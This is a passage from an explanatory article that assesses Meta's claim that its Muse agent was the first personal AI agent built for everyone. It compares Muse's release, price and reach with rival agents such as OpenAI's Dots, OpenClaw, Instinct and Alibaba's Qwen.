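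Gates is not known to have given this defence himself, though it fits what he has said for years. In January 2023 he told Reddit users that ChatGPT "gives a glimpse of what is to come", and his essay that November contrasted a travel bot with a true agent. In August 2026 he predicted that people would stop buying things themselves: "You’ll just go to your personal agent." He could easily see ChatGPT as the preview and Muse as the product. But the defence works only if he meant "AI agent" when he said "AI product".

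It also has a problem with dates, because ChatGPT could carry out tasks long before Muse existed. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025. It later combined Operator with a research tool to make ChatGPT agent, according to The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies*. ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025, nearly 14 months before Muse. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reported that it had its own virtual computer and could plan a breakfast menu and shop for the ingredients. Anyone with a $20 subscription could use it, but OpenAI initially limited those subscribers to 40 requests a month, which is hardly enough for a daily assistant.

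In July 2026, two months before Muse, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for long jobs that involve several apps and files. The Decoder reported that people on every plan, including the free one, could use it immediately through the desktop app. Price was therefore no longer a complete barrier to using an agent. But OpenAI designed ChatGPT Work mainly for work, and a desktop program is less convenient for someone who wants to book dinner from a phone.

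Muse and ChatGPT can both act for their users. Muse's advantage was that it could pursue a goal for weeks and contact its user first, with a free allowance large enough for daily use. At launch, Axios described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. These differences matter to users, but they are much smaller than the difference between giving advice and carrying out the task.

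### The agents compared

The table lists the main agents in order of release.

| Agent | Released | Price | Who can use it | What it does | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | $20 a month or more | Paying subscribers | Browses the web and completes one job at a time | Unclear |
| OpenClaw | November 2025, under another name | Free, but users supply a computer and usually pay for a model | Anyone able to set it up | Controls a browser, files and apps, and works on a schedule | Over 100,000 GitHub stars by the end of January 2026 |
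| ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | Free with limits; more on paid plans | At first, desktop users on any plan | Long jobs that involve several apps and files | Unclear |
| Instinct | By August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Searches, bookings and orders | Unclear |
| Muse | 8 September 2026 | Free; subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month | Adults in the US, later Canada, the UK and the EU | Errands, shopping, email and long-term goals | Over 10 million people set up by 21 October |
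| Dots | 29 September 2026 | $100 a month, then $20 from 2 December | Adults with a subscription | Errands, shopping, email and work projects | Unclear |
| Claude Duet | 21 October 2026, as a research preview | Unclear | Unclear | Works continuously for its user | Unclear |

**OpenClaw** has the best claim to being the first agent of Muse's kind. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it became popular among programmers early in 2026. In the interview Huxiu published, Wang recalled that OpenClaw and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 showed many people around that time what agents might become. OpenClaw's 100,000 GitHub stars indicate a lot of interest but not how many people ran the program, since a star is only a bookmark.

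OpenClaw could already do most of what Muse does, but it was hardly a consumer product. Zuckerberg told Sources that he didn't expect billions of people to "buy a Mac Studio and configure it" at home. Steinberger, whose agent inspired Muse, joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the company later released Dots.

**Instinct** is harder for Gates to dismiss because it competed for the same ordinary users. It had suddenly become popular in August, according to the New York Times account of Meta's decision to launch, so it probably came out at least a few weeks before Muse. *Sources* mentions another start-up, Town, that was already pursuing the same market. The case for Muse over Instinct therefore depends on quality and size. MBI Deep Dives found Muse much faster. There is no confirmed count of Instinct's users, so "popular" could mean 50,000 people or two million.

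**Dots** came out 21 days after Muse, so they can't have been first. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each Dot had its own cloud computer and could connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI can't have built all this in three weeks, despite that headline, so the two companies must have been working on the same kind of product at the same time. When Gates made his remark, a personal Dot required a plan costing at least $100 a month.

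A Dot can now do much of what Muse can. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can watch apartment listings, notice that a recent purchase has gone on sale, and ask its owner before requesting a refund of the difference. American subscribers can let it pay through ChatGPT Wallet, but they must approve every purchase. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) add that some American subscribers could text their Dots from 28 October.

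OpenAI lowered the price of Dots on 2 December after making it cheaper to run. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's newer models, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. OpenAI measured this with LifeVal, its own test of errands such as ordering groceries, booking classes and unsubscribing from email lists. Dots still has no free version. If Dots had launched at $20 in September, Muse's lead would have looked much less impressive.

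### Google, Apple, Microsoft and Chinese companies

Apple, Microsoft and Google also had the idea before Muse. Apple announced a version of Siri in June 2024 that would use personal information and act across apps, then postponed it in March 2025. Microsoft announced Copilot Actions in April 2025 to book tickets and restaurant tables through partner websites. Google released Gemini Agent to Americans in November 2025, but only on a plan that cost $250 a month. Of the three, only Google had clearly released a broad agent by the end of 2025, and few households would pay that much for one.

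China provides stronger counterexamples. A Chinese-founded start-up released Manus, an agent with its own virtual computer, in March 2025. In December 2025 ByteDance, TikTok's creator, introduced a phone whose assistant could operate other companies' apps. Some of those companies soon blocked the assistant, much as Amazon later blocked Muse.

Alibaba's Qwen app is the most serious challenge to Gates's claim. From January 2026, people in China could use it to order food, shop, book travel and pay without leaving the conversation. The app was free, and Alibaba said it had more than 100 million monthly users. It was narrower than Muse because it worked mostly within Alibaba's own shopping, travel and payment services and usually acted only when asked. Still, people who had already been shopping through Qwen for months would probably find the claim strange.

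### "Built for Everyone"

Meta called Muse "The World’s First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". OpenClaw, Instinct and Qwen make it doubtful that Muse was the first personal AI agent, and its limited availability makes "Built for Everyone" doubtful too.

At launch, Meta offered Muse only to adults in the United States, who make up about 3% of the world's population. Even after the European release on 7 December, Muse was available in only 30 countries, whose adults make up about one in 11 of the world's people. By comparison, OpenAI was selling its cheap ChatGPT Go subscription in more than 170 countries by early 2026.

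Meta could fairly reply that "built for" describes the design. Zuckerberg said he wanted something he could hand to anyone in his family, whatever their technical ability, and reviewers agreed that Muse was easy to learn. If so, the headline describes an ambition and is hard to disprove, but OpenAI could have written much the same about its own agent.

Muse was not first in every market where Meta sells it. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) credited OpenAI with beating Meta to Europe. That is wrong for Britain, where Muse arrived eight days before Dots, but right for the European Union, where Dots became available for $20 five days before Muse arrived.
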